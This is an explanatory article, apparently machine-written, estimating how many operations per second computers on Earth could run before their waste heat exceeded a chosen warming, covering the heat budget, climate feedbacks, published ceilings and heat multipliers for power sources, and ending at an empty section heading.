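# How much computation Earth could host within its heat budget

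## What the bound measures and the quantities it needs

The heat-limited bound on computation is an estimate of how many operations per second computers on Earth could perform before their waste heat warmed the planet by more than a chosen amount. Computers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, and Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. As long as every operation uses some energy, a limit on extra heat also limits computation. The estimate is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems run on large numbers of chips that use a lot of power. Dividing the total by the operations per second assumed necessary to do one person's work converts it into a number of AI workers.

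The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The bound covers only computers on Earth, because a computer in orbit radiates its heat to space without first warming the planet.

### The central formula

The bound is a product of a few factors:

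operations per second = H × s × (FLOP/J) ÷ (m × u)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Step that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Heat budget: the extra heat that human activity may release on Earth without exceeding a chosen warming | watts | Setting the heat budget, from climate physics and a choice of tolerable warming |
| s | Compute share: the fraction of the heat budget left for computing after all other uses | none | Going from the heat budget to power for chips |
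| m | Heat multiplier: watts of net added heat for each watt of electricity delivered | none | The same step, from the choice of power source |
| u | Facility overhead: total data-center power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment | none | The same step, from data-center engineering |
| FLOP/J | Energy efficiency: operations performed per joule of energy turned into heat | FLOP per joule, in a stated number format | Finding the operations per joule of present chips and of possible later ones |

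H times s is the heat that computing may add. Dividing by m gives the electricity delivered to data centers, and dividing by u removes the electricity used for cooling and other equipment around the computers, leaving the power at the chips in joules per second. Multiplying by operations per joule gives operations per second.

The bound includes a heat multiplier because the budget counts only net added heat, meaning heat that Earth would not have had to shed if nobody had used the energy. The energy in coal and uranium would have stayed in the ground, so using them as fuel adds all of it, including the power station's waste heat. Sunlight would mostly have warmed the surface anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026) make the same distinction in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, where fossil and nuclear fuels add "net-new" heat and solar and wind power redirect existing heat flows. They call solar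 and wind power thermodynamically safe, but a dark solar panel on pale sand adds some heat by absorbing light that the sand would have reflected.

An energy efficiency figure in FLOP/J needs to state its number format because operations on numbers with fewer bits take less energy. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP4 in 4. Leaving out the format is one of the easiest mistakes to make with the formula, and it can make the figure misleading by a large factor.

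Round numbers give the shape of the answer. Take a heat budget of 500 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), of which about 75 TW reaches chips, so that s ÷ (m × u) comes to 0.15. For the chips, assume a trillion FP16 operations per joule. That is slightly below the rating of the H100, a data-center chip from the company Nvidia: Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite 989.4 trillion FP16 operations per second for it, at a power draw of several hundred watts. The product is

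75 × 10¹² J/s × 10¹² FLOP/J = 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s,

or the rated speed of some 76 billion H100s, about nine for every person alive. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on AI-driven growth, uses 10¹³ FLOP/J as its round figure for present chips, without naming a format. With that figure the same 75 TW supports 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s. Every factor enters in simple proportion, so a tenfold error in any one of them is a tenfold error in the result.

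### Power, energy and heat

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. Statistics of energy use normally give the total for a year, in exajoules (10¹⁸ joules) or terawatt-hours, so comparing them with a heat budget, which is a power, requires dividing by the length of the year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from a world energy demand of 633 exajoules a year. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this is an average of 20 terawatts (TW). A budget of 500 TW is 25 times as much.

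The heat budget is a power, measured in watts, because Earth continuously loses heat to space. A single burst of heat warms the planet slightly and temporarily, while a steady release keeps it warmer for as long as the release lasts. How much warmer the planet eventually gets depends on the rate of release.

Nearly all of a computer's electricity becomes heat, because a chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. To represent a 1 or a 0, it charges and then discharges tiny wires and transistors (the switches that make up a processor). Ho and colleagues note that present devices do this rapidly and lose most of the stored electrical energy as heat. Current also leaks through transistors that are not switching, which produces more heat. Results leave the building as faint electrical or optical signals, which become heat in the equipment that receives them. Friction slows the air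 moved by the fans and warms it. Murphy points out in *Limits to economic growth* that nearly all energy use on Earth ends as waste heat.

A cooling system moves heat from the chips to the air or a river and adds heat from its own pumps and compressors. Better cooling lowers u and protects the chips, but the planet still has to radiate every joule the chips release.

### How Earth sheds heat

Earth absorbs sunlight and emits infrared radiation. Its temperature holds steady when the two flows are equal. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero. A 1% rise in absolute temperature therefore raises the radiation by about 4%. Murphy writes the balance, with human heat included, in a form equivalent to

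F(1 − α)πR² + P = 4πR²σT⁴.

Here F is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the fraction that Earth reflects, about 0.29. R is Earth's radius, P is the power that civilization releases, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²/K⁴) and T is the temperature. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area πR² but emits infrared from its whole sphere, whose area is four times larger. Averaged over the sphere, Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. Without human heat, the equation gives 255 K, or −18 °C. The surface is warmer because greenhouse gases absorb infrared from the ground, so that much of the radiation reaching space comes from colder air higher up. Murphy allows for this by adding 33 K, which gives a surface temperature of about 15 °C.

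Climate scientists state changes in this balance in watts per square metre of Earth's whole surface. The surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so

1 W/m² over the whole surface = about 510 TW.

A heat budget of 500 TW is thus about 1 W/m², and present energy use of 20 TW is 0.04 W/m². With an extra 500 TW, T has to rise by about a quarter of a degree for the equation to balance again. The real warming would be larger because this figure leaves out feedbacks: warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. The size of this additional warming is addressed in the step that sets the heat budget.

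A heat budget that mixed the equation's two areas, Earth's disc and its whole surface, would be wrong by a factor of four. Murphy divides the 14 TW of heat civilization released in 2000 by the area of the disc, which gives roughly 0.1 W/m². Dividing by the whole surface gives 0.03 W/m². He then compares his 0.1 W/m² with the present climate imbalance of about 1 W/m², which is averaged over the whole surface, and concludes that the imbalance is ten times larger. When both are averaged over the whole surface, the imbalance is over thirty times larger. His argument still holds after this correction.

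### Landauer's principle

Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat for erasing information, which is one kind of step in a computation. Erasing one bit releases at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of heat, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits can be erased per joule of heat released.

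Logic gates typically release 100,000 times as much heat as the Landauer minimum, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026). The minimum applies to erased bits, not floating-point operations, so a limit in FLOP/J requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. A computer that avoided erasing bits would not be subject to the minimum. Ho and colleagues give the minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, which is k<sub>B</sub>T without the factor ln 2. This error is small compared with the other uncertainties in their estimate, which are factors of ten or more.

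### Physical bound, chosen tolerance and forecast

The heat-limited bound depends on a judgment about how much warming is tolerable, as well as on the physics relating watts to degrees. Someone who accepts twice the warming gets roughly twice the heat budget and twice the computing. Other limits on computing follow from the laws of nature alone. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives a maximum speed for any computer from constants of nature such as the gravitational constant, and Landauer's principle is also a limit of this kind.

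A thermal limit can depend on a chosen threshold even when it is described as physical. Nachtrieb and Smith define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C, and they call it a hard physical limit. That threshold is the boiling point of water, far beyond any warming that people could survive. Their figures imply roughly 440,000 TW of human heat at that point, nearly 900 times the 500 TW budget. Using that figure as H in the formula would give the computing capacity of an uninhabitable Earth.

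Even with H chosen, the result is an upper bound only if the other factors are at the favourable ends of their ranges, with a large compute share, low m and u, and the best efficiency the technology allows. Central values give an estimate of the ceiling, and the true ceiling may be higher. Ho and colleagues use "upper bound" in this looser sense. They aim to estimate the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present processors, to within a factor of ten, and they exclude devices that avoid erasing information.

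A forecast also requires a growth rate and some reason to expect growth to continue until the bound stops it. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, the time to any limit is t = k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate of energy demand and k depends mainly on the logarithm of the ratio between the limit and present demand. They assume the growth rates rather than derive them from physics, and they list reasons, such as rising electricity prices, why growth might slow before reaching the limit. Murphy extends a growth rate of 2.3% a year until the oceans boil, but says outright that this is not a prediction. He considers it implausible that the economy will ever grow enough for waste heat to become a real concern, and he treats the absurd result as evidence that growth in energy use will end early.

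Zhu and Zhu conflate these ideas in Part II of their work. They take 0.3 °C as the warming still available before 1.5 °C and multiply it by the heat capacity of the climate system, which gives a budget of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They then divide by Earth's energy imbalance, the excess of absorbed sunlight over outgoing radiation, to get 6.5 years. The imbalance they use, 1.36 W/m², is almost 700 TW. All human energy use is about 20 TW, so the heat that machines release can account for only a few percent of the imbalance. The rest is sunlight that the planet retains, mainly because of greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu partly acknowledge this when they name carbon emissions as the main driver. Their countdown is a rough projection of greenhouse warming and does not limit how much power computers could use.

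### Who makes such estimates, and why

The oldest motive is to study growth. Murphy uses waste heat to argue that energy use, and eventually the economy, cannot expand indefinitely. Nachtrieb and Smith, who work in system dynamics (the modeling of stocks, flows and feedbacks), ask how much AI shortens the time to successive limits on energy. In astrophysics, *Waste Heat and Habitability (2024)* examines how long Earth-like planets could stay habitable if a technological species on them kept increasing its energy use exponentially.

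Other authors start from computing. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) reports on a working paper by Laughlin and Adams, who combined Landauer's limit with the growth of computing and expected computing's power demand to exceed the planet's total power input in about a century. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, which summarizes work by Ho and colleagues, gives a more immediate reason to estimate a limit. If chips are already close to their limit, research within the present technology will soon bring diminishing returns, and forecasts of AI hardware have to account for that.

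To estimate where rapid AI-driven growth would stop, Forethought sets aside human constraints and multiplies the possible gains in software, chip technology and chip production. It bases its limit for chip production on Earth on the sunlight that solar panels could capture, about 3,000 times present energy use, rather than on heat. With present use at 20 TW, that is 60,000 TW, or 120 times the 500 TW heat budget. A limit on energy supply can therefore be far above a limit on tolerable heat, although the two totals are not directly comparable because not all captured sunlight is net added heat.

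The published calculation closest to the central formula is by the researcher Carl Shulman, in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2024) as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Shulman supposes that people could harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or otherwise come close to the energy use that Earth can sustain, and puts this at a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if AI hardware and software matched the brain's efficiency, each person's allowance would support 50,000 brain equivalents. Dividing by 20 watts replaces both the FLOP/J term and the conversion from operations to workers, which makes the method short but makes the whole answer depend on computers becoming as efficient as brains. For eight billion people, the allowance adds up to 8,000 TW, sixteen times the 500 TW budget. Shulman reaches it mainly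 through sunlight, and says that the release of heat would be the limit for nuclear power.

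## Setting the heat budget: how many watts Earth could tolerate

To set a heat budget, choose a tolerable warming, convert it into watts per square metre and multiply by the area of Earth's surface. As a formula, this is

H = ΔT × λ × A.

ΔT is the chosen warming in kelvins (one kelvin equals one degree Celsius of warming), and A is Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat per square metre that keeps the planet one kelvin warmer. The area is known and the warming is chosen, so nearly all the scientific uncertainty is in λ. Its value depends mostly on whether the calculation includes climate feedbacks, which are changes in water vapour, ice and clouds that strengthen or weaken an initial warming.

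### The conversion without feedbacks

*Waste Heat and Habitability* gives a simple formula for the warming of the surface. It applies the balance from the previous section at ground level, with a factor for the infrared that the atmosphere holds back. When human heat is small compared with sunlight, this factor cancels and leaves

ΔT ≈ T × Q ÷ [F(1 − α)].

Q is human heat per square metre, and T is the surface temperature without it, 288 K. F and α are again the incoming sunlight and the fraction of it that Earth reflects, here rounded to 0.3. Each watt per square metre then warms the surface by 0.30 K, so λ is 3.3 W/m² per kelvin. Spread over Earth's surface, 500 TW is 0.98 W/m² and causes about 0.3 K of warming. The balance equation in the previous section gave a quarter of a degree because it describes the colder level, at 255 K, from which Earth radiates to space. Both temperatures rise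 by the same 0.1%, so the warmer surface warms by slightly more degrees.

This formula holds the atmosphere fixed while the planet warms, so *Waste Heat and Habitability* treats its results as underestimates. The paper also compares the formula with climate simulations by Mark Flanner. For a human heat release of 1.2 W/m² over the continental United States and western Europe, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 K. The results are fairly close, but this is a weak test of a global budget because winds carry heat out of the two regions, so they warm less than they would if the whole planet released heat at that rate.

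### The conversion with feedbacks

Besides the extra water vapour, melting snow and ice add to the warming by uncovering darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists express the combined effect of the feedbacks as the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO₂). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 K in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K and a very likely range of 2 to 5 K.

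The same report put the extra heating from a doubling of CO₂ at about 3.9 W/m². Dividing this by 3 K gives a λ of 1.3 W/m² per kelvin, so any heat budget is about two-fifths of what it would be without feedbacks. At this value, 500 TW eventually warms the planet by 0.98 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.8 K. The IPCC's likely range for the sensitivity gives 0.6 to 1.0 K.

This conversion treats a watt of waste heat like a watt of heating from CO₂. That is a reasonable first approximation because Earth has to shed both as infrared, although the warming depends somewhat on where the heat enters the climate system.

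Recent measurements allow a rough check. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main figures, gives a human radiative forcing of 3.10 W/m² in 2025. This forcing is the heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences before the planet warms in response. The energy imbalance, the part of this heating that Earth does not yet radiate away, averaged 1.12 W/m² over 2013–2025. Human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C. That warming has offset about 2.0 W/m² of the forcing, or 1.4 W/m² per kelvin, and at this rate 500 TW would cause 0.7 K of warming. The forcing is uncertain, largely because of airborne particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. Its range of 2.35 to 3.83 W/m² gives a warming of 0.5 to 1.1 K.

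All these figures are for eventual warming. Forster and colleagues note that the ocean took up about 91% of the excess heat between 1971 and 2018, and the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. A steady release of 500 TW would therefore warm Earth by less than 0.8 K in its first decades. A budget that relied on this delay would leave part of the warming to later generations, unless the release stopped first.

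The table gives budgets for four choices of warming. The likely range uses climate sensitivities of 4 K and 2.5 K.

| Tolerable warming | Added heat, with feedbacks | Heat budget, with feedbacks | Likely range | Heat budget, without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 K | 0.13 W/m² | 66 TW | 50–80 TW | 170 TW |
| 0.5 K | 0.65 W/m² | 330 TW | 250–400 TW | 840 TW |
| 1 K | 1.3 W/m² | 660 TW | 500–800 TW | 1,700 TW |
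| 3 K | 3.9 W/m² | 2,000 TW | 1,500–2,400 TW | 5,100 TW |

The budget depends far more on how much warming is allowed than on the remaining uncertainty about the climate. It grows thirtyfold from the first row to the last, but differs by a factor of 1.6 between the two ends of the likely range.

### The 254 K calculation

A common shortcut applies the Stefan–Boltzmann law to an Earth without a greenhouse effect. Absorbed sunlight alone would keep such a planet at 254 K. Raising human power a thousandfold from 19 TW would add 37 W/m² and warm the planet by about 9.5 K, to about 264 K.

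The missing greenhouse effect makes little difference by itself, although it looks like the main flaw. Added heat raises the temperature by the same proportion whether the starting point is 254 K or 288 K, so correcting the starting point only raises the warming from 9.5 K to 10.8 K. The fixed 33 K that Murphy adds makes the surface temperature realistic but doesn't change the amount of warming.

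The larger error comes from leaving out feedbacks. With λ at 1.3 W/m² per kelvin, 37 W/m² causes about 29 K of warming, nearly three times the shortcut's estimate. This figure is rough, because a λ that fits today's climate may not hold for a much hotter one. A thousandfold rise in power would be disastrous by either estimate.

The error does more harm when someone uses the shortcut to set a budget. For a tolerable warming of 1 K, the 254 K Earth gives a budget of about 1,900 TW, compared with 660 TW in the table. An estimate of how much computing Earth could host would then be almost three times too high, even if its assumptions about chips were correct.

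*Climate and Energy Assessment of SPS and Alternatives*, an official 1980 study of solar power satellites and competing energy sources, used the same method. Starting from a radiating temperature of 255 K, it calculated that 33.5 TW of human heat, its projection for 2000, would warm the planet by 0.019 K. With feedbacks, the warming is about 0.05 K. The study's conclusion that the warming would be too small to notice still holds, especially since Murphy's figure for actual heat release in 2000 is only 14 TW.

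### Present heat release and Earth's energy imbalance

Human energy use now releases 20 TW of heat, which eventually warms the planet by about 0.03 K once climate feedbacks are included. Waste heat therefore contributes little to present warming, but it would become a concern if energy use grew much larger.

For scale, Earth's energy imbalance averaged 1.12 W/m² in 2013–2025, according to Forster and colleagues. That is about 570 TW, or nearly 30 times human energy use. The 90% confidence interval is 0.78 to 1.46 W/m², or 400 to 745 TW. The 1.36 W/m² in Zhu and Zhu's countdown lies in the upper part of this interval. The average imbalance rose from 0.40 W/m² in 1976–1995 to 1.04 W/m² in 2006–2025.

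The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) that the ocean has absorbed about eighteen times annual human energy use each year for the past two decades. That is about 360 TW, while the figures from Forster and colleagues imply about 480 TW for the ocean over a similar period.

Earth's energy imbalance is a useful reference for a heat budget, but it does not measure how much heat Earth could tolerate, because it shrinks as the planet warms. If greenhouse forcing stayed constant for centuries, the imbalance would fall to zero, but the planet would remain hotter. A steady release of waste heat acts as a forcing, so it is better to compare it with the present human forcing of 3.10 W/m², or about 1,600 TW. That is 80 times the heat humans now release and about three times the 500 TW budget.

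### Published ceilings and what they assumed

Concern about waste heat grew when energy use was rising fast. Llewellyn and Washington (1977) wrote in *Regional and Global Aspects* that world energy use had grown about 3.5% a year over the preceding 50 years, and about 5.5% a year in the latter half of that period. At 5.5% a year, energy use grows about 200-fold in a century. In *Thermal Limits to World Energy-Use*, first drafted in 1970, Lovins (2017) warned that heat from such growth might seriously disturb the global climate in about 100 years. He considered plans for large amounts of nuclear energy premature until scientists understood climate feedbacks better.

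Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Philip Hammond, who ran a nuclear desalination program, were more optimistic. In *Limits to the Use of Energy* (1970), they projected that an industrial society would need up to 20 kilowatts of heat per person, twice the American level at the time, according to *Climate and Energy Assessment of SPS and Alternatives*. For ten billion people, this comes to 200 TW.

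Hammond and Weinberg's later article, *Global Effects of Increased Use of Energy* (1972), tentatively concluded that global upsets in weather and temperature were very unlikely if people could spread the heat over wide areas of land or into the sea, but called for much more study. The National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) reached a similar figure. It estimated that ten billion people, each using several times as much energy as people did then, would release about 120 TW of heat, a thousandth of the net radiation Earth receives from the sun. Both estimates are levels of demand that the climate might tolerate, and the true ceiling could be higher.

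In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) asked how many nanorobots, hypothetical machines about a thousandth of a millimetre across, could run at once. He proposed a ceiling called the "hypsithermal limit", the human heat release at which the global energy balance would begin to suffer seriously. He set it at about 10¹⁵ watts, or 1,000 TW, and called this a fairly liberal estimate. Divided among ten billion people, it allows 100 kilowatts each, enough to run about 10 kilograms of nanorobots continuously.

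Freitas compared this limit with other energy flows rather than calculating it from a chosen amount of warming. These flows included the 12 TW that people used in 1998 and the roughly 100 TW that passes through the world's vegetation. He cited speculation that about 2,000 TW, roughly 1% of incoming sunlight, might melt the polar ice caps. He left aside changes in greenhouse gases and water vapour. He also inferred from global warming data that an important threshold lay within a factor of ten of the roughly 10 TW that people then released. The conversion from watts to warming does not support this, since a release of 100 TW eventually causes only about 0.15 K of warming. The warming in the data also came mainly from greenhouse gases.

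He also gave a much stricter limit of about 10 TW, in case the public insisted on better protection of the terrestrial habitat. Present energy use is already about twice that. His two limits differ a hundredfold because they assume different levels of public caution.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's *Long-Term Global Heating From Energy Usage* (2008) frames its argument in terms of temperature. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes his warning that society could face "a fundamental limit to growth" within 1,000 years, from unavoidable heating of roughly 3 °C. He assumed that population levels off at nine billion by 2100 and that developed countries increase their use of non-renewable energy by 1% a year. He also assumed that developing countries increase theirs by about 5% a year until they catch up in the mid-22nd century, and by 1% afterwards.

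Under these assumptions, Chaisson expected 3 °C of warming in about 320 years and 10 °C in about 450, even without CO₂ emissions. *Waste Heat and Habitability* cites him for about 10 K of warming in 350 years if energy trends stay similar to today's, so the date is sensitive to the growth rate. His 3 °C corresponds to a heat budget of 2,000 TW with feedbacks and 5,100 TW without them.

The next table puts these figures on the same scale, using a λ of 1.3 W/m² per kelvin.

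| Source | Basis | Heat release | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, strict limit | Human heat release in the 1990s | 10 TW | 0.02 K |
| National Research Council | Demand of ten billion people | 120 TW | 0.2 K |
| Weinberg and Hammond | 20 kW each for ten billion people | 200 TW | 0.3 K |
| Freitas, liberal limit | Comparison with natural energy flows | 1,000 TW | 1.5 K |
| Chaisson | Warming of 3 °C | 2,000 TW | 3 K |

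The 500 TW budget lies between the demand estimates and Freitas's liberal limit. None of these sources establishes how much warming Earth can tolerate.

### Why the tolerable warming is a value judgement

How much warming is acceptable depends on what people want to protect. *Waste Heat and Habitability* lists several possible thresholds. One study found that rapid warming of about 6 K might collapse global biodiversity. Another proposed that heat stress from 12 K of warming could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. With the λ of 1.3 W/m² per kelvin, these thresholds correspond to roughly 4,000 and 8,000 TW, although the conversion becomes less reliable as warming increases.

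At a surface temperature of around 330 K (57 °C), Earth could begin to lose its water through a moist greenhouse effect. Reaching that temperature would take about 88,000 TW of human heat if feedbacks are ignored. Machines can operate at temperatures that would kill people, so a limit for machines alone could be higher still, such as Nachtrieb and Smith's 373 K. The 500 TW budget is a limit for a planet where people and present ecosystems continue to live.

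Human heat also varies widely by region. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), puts it at 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² over western Europe, about 10 and 17 times the present global mean. If 500 TW were distributed as human heat is today, the two regions would receive roughly 10 and 17 W/m². This is why Hammond and Weinberg's optimism depended on spreading the heat widely.

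Land also warms faster than the ocean. Forster and colleagues estimate that land warmed by 1.81 °C in 2016–2025, compared with 1.26 °C for the whole planet. At the same ratio, a global warming of 0.8 K would mean about 1.1 K on land. People in industrial regions may therefore find a global budget much less tolerable than the average suggests.

Greenhouse gases may also use up the allowable warming. If people will accept at most 1.5 °C above the late 19th century, the 1.37 °C of human-induced warming in 2025 left 0.13 °C, which corresponds to a heat budget of about 85 TW. The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* says warming will probably pass 1.5 °C in about four years, after which this budget would be zero.

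The planet has not finished warming in response to the present forcing. If the forcing stayed at 3.10 W/m², it would eventually cause about 2.4 K of warming at the central sensitivity, which would exceed even a 2 °C limit. Anyone setting a heat budget therefore has to say whether the chosen warming includes greenhouse warming or comes on top of it.

People could make room for waste heat by reducing greenhouse forcing, since each watt per square metre removed frees 510 TW. Freitas ruled out large cuts in CO₂ and water vapour to raise his ceiling, because he thought they would disturb the present ecology. But a cut of 1 W/m² would undo only about a third of the forcing people have already caused. To use the 500 TW budget, people would have to either make such a cut or accept about 0.8 K of warming on top of greenhouse warming.

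## From the planet's heat budget to power for chips

Three factors in the central formula, the compute share s, the heat multiplier m and the facility overhead u, convert the heat budget into power for chips:

power at the chips = H × s ÷ (m × u).

In the running example, computing gets half of the 500 TW heat budget. Fission plants supply the electricity and release 3 W of heat per watt of electricity (m = 3). Data centers draw 1.1 W for each watt that reaches the chips, so the chips receive about 75 TW. The power source matters most, because m ranges from about 3 to almost zero depending on the source.

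### Heat from fuels, wind and orbit

A nuclear fission plant with an efficiency of 33% releases about 3 W of heat for each watt of electricity: 2 W at the plant and 1 W wherever someone uses the electricity. For any plant that runs on heat from fuel,

m = 1 ÷ efficiency.

*Thermal emissions and climate change* (Cowern and Ahn, 2008) assumes efficiencies of 35% to 50% for nuclear and fossil plants, which puts m between 2.9 and 2. No heat engine can exceed the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T<sub>C</sub>/T<sub>H</sub>, where T<sub>C</sub> and T<sub>H</sub> are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. With steam at 600 K and cooling water at 300 K, the limit is 50%, so m cannot fall below 2. Hotter steam would lower m, but it would stay above 1 because the electricity itself ends up as heat.

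The same formula applies to a fusion plant that makes electricity from heat. Cowern and Ahn conclude that fusion could not meet their standard for thermal emissions unless geoengineering offset its heat. They also count geothermal plants as sources of added heat. Losses on the way to the user raise m further. If the grid loses 5% of the electricity, fission's m rises from 3.0 to 3.2.

Wind power has a multiplier close to zero because friction would have turned the wind's energy into heat anyway. A turbine only changes where this happens. The same is true of waves and tides. Cowern and Ahn count only the heat from building and maintaining the equipment, plus possible small climate changes from disturbing natural flows. But *Waste Heat and Habitability* leaves open whether wind, hydroelectric and tidal power could supply a society whose energy use keeps growing exponentially.

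Ocean thermal energy conversion, which runs an engine between warm surface water and the cold deep ocean, cools the surface. At the 6% efficiency that Cowern and Ahn assume, generating each watt of electricity removes a net 16 W of heat from the surface. They treat the return of this heat as negligible over the period they study. A long-term heat budget must include it, because the deep ocean eventually releases the heat and the cooler surface radiates less to space in the meantime.

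Satellites that beamed solar power down to Earth would have a multiplier slightly above 1. They would collect sunlight that would otherwise miss the planet, so all the power they delivered would be new heat. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) points out that orbit has almost unlimited room for panels, but using the energy on Earth still runs into thermodynamic limits. Moving the computers into orbit would avoid the problem.

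### Heat from solar panels

The heat that solar panels add depends on how much darker they are than the ground they cover. Cowern and Ahn give it as

(a<sub>t</sub> − a<sub>c</sub>) × φ × A,

where a<sub>t</sub> is the albedo of the terrain (the fraction of sunlight it reflects), a<sub>c</sub> is the albedo of the panels, φ is the sunlight per square metre and A is the area of the panels. The electricity is ε × φ × A, with ε the panels' efficiency. Dividing the heat by the electricity gives the multiplier:

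m = (a<sub>t</sub> − a<sub>c</sub>) ÷ ε.

Suppose 100 W of sunlight falls on pale ground that reflects 35% of it. The ground absorbs 65 W. Panels that reflect 10% absorb 90 W and, at 20% efficiency, turn 20 W of this into electricity. Earth absorbs 25 W more and the panels produce 20 W of electricity, so m is 25/20, or 1.25. For ground that reflects 15%, the added heat is 5 W and m is 0.25, and for ground as dark as the panels, m is zero.

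Cowern and Ahn put the albedo of hot, flat desert at 0.25 to 0.45, so the same panels would have a multiplier between 0.75 and 1.75 there. Doubling the panels' efficiency would halve the multiplier. Zhu and Zhu's description of solar power as thermodynamically safe is therefore a fair approximation on dark ground but not in a bright desert, where a watt of solar electricity can add more than a watt of heat.

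*Waste Heat and Habitability* derives a smaller multiplier, (A − A<sub>s</sub>) ÷ (1 − A<sub>s</sub>), where A is the planet's albedo and A<sub>s</sub> the panels'. With the albedos of the pale-ground example, it gives 0.28 instead of 1.25. The paper counts all the light that panels absorb as usable power, while real panels convert only about a fifth of the sunlight, so it presents its value as a lower bound. It also uses an albedo of 0.3 for the whole planet, but much of that comes from clouds, which panels on the ground do not replace.

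Darkening the ground adds less heat to the planet than the formula suggests, because some of the light that pale ground reflects never gets back to space. The air absorbs it or clouds send it down again. If a fifth of the reflected light failed to escape, 1.25 would become 1.0. Clouds also dim the sunlight on its way down, so *Active Amplification of the Terrestrial Albedo to Mitigate Climate Change* bases its estimates of albedo changes on the sunlight that reaches the ground. This dimming does not affect m, because it reduces the electricity and the added heat in the same proportion.

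Existing solar farms have darkened the ground much less than the pale-ground example assumes. *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms on albedo, vegetation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare 116 large solar farms with their surroundings and found an average albedo drop of 0.016, compared with 0.25 in the example. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide* (2024) also reports a small effect. Because the satellite data blend the panels with the ground between them, the multiplier m is the albedo drop divided by the efficiency of the whole site. If panels with 20% efficiency cover a third of a site, the site converts about 7% of its sunlight, and m is 0.24. Dividing by the panel efficiency alone would give 0.08, which is too low.

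Xu and colleagues also found a strong cooling effect on the land surface at the farms. That cooling is local and leaves m unchanged, because the electricity becomes heat wherever people use it. *Assessing the dual radiative consequences of urban PV integration*, by Zhou, Marathe and colleagues, weighs the heat from darker roofs in cities against the carbon dioxide emissions that the panels avoid. The multiplier leaves out those avoided emissions, a benefit that further panels provide only until the grid stops burning fossil fuels.

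Better panels could in principle push m below zero. Cowern and Ahn model a cell that reflects the infrared light it cannot convert. Such a cell can reflect more sunlight than the ground and still generate electricity, though they call the idea speculative and their model simplified. They also propose offsetting ordinary panels by brightening other land, and estimate that at 50% efficiency this would require brightening an area roughly a tenth the size of the panels. But with their reflectivities of 0.3 for the ground and nearly zero for the panels, their equation implies that the brightened area would have to be at least 30% as large as the panels, even if it went from perfectly black to perfectly reflective under the same sunlight.

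### When sunlit area is the limit

With a small enough heat multiplier, solar-powered computing would run out of land before it used up its heat budget. Assume that the ground receives 200 W/m² of sunlight on average over day and night, so that panels with 20% efficiency deliver 40 W/m². Computing's 250 TW share of the heat budget then allows the following:

| Ground under the panels | m | Electricity allowed by heat | Panel area needed |
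|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects 35% | 1.25 | 200 TW | 5 million km² |
| Reflects 15% | 0.25 | 1,000 TW | 25 million km² |
| As dark as the panels | 0 | No limit from heat | Limited by available land |

Panels covering 25 million km² would take up about a sixth of all land, and the gaps between rows would add to that. By comparison, Cowern and Ahn consider a worldwide plan with 1.8 million km² of collectors by 2100. For panels on dark ground, the limit depends on how much sunlit land people are willing to cover.

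Heat would become the limit again if panels covered enough of the planet. *Waste Heat and Habitability* considers the extreme case of panels that catch all the sunlight reaching Earth and reflect none. They would add about 100 W/m² of heat, or about 52,000 TW, a hundred times the 500 TW budget.

### The share left for computing

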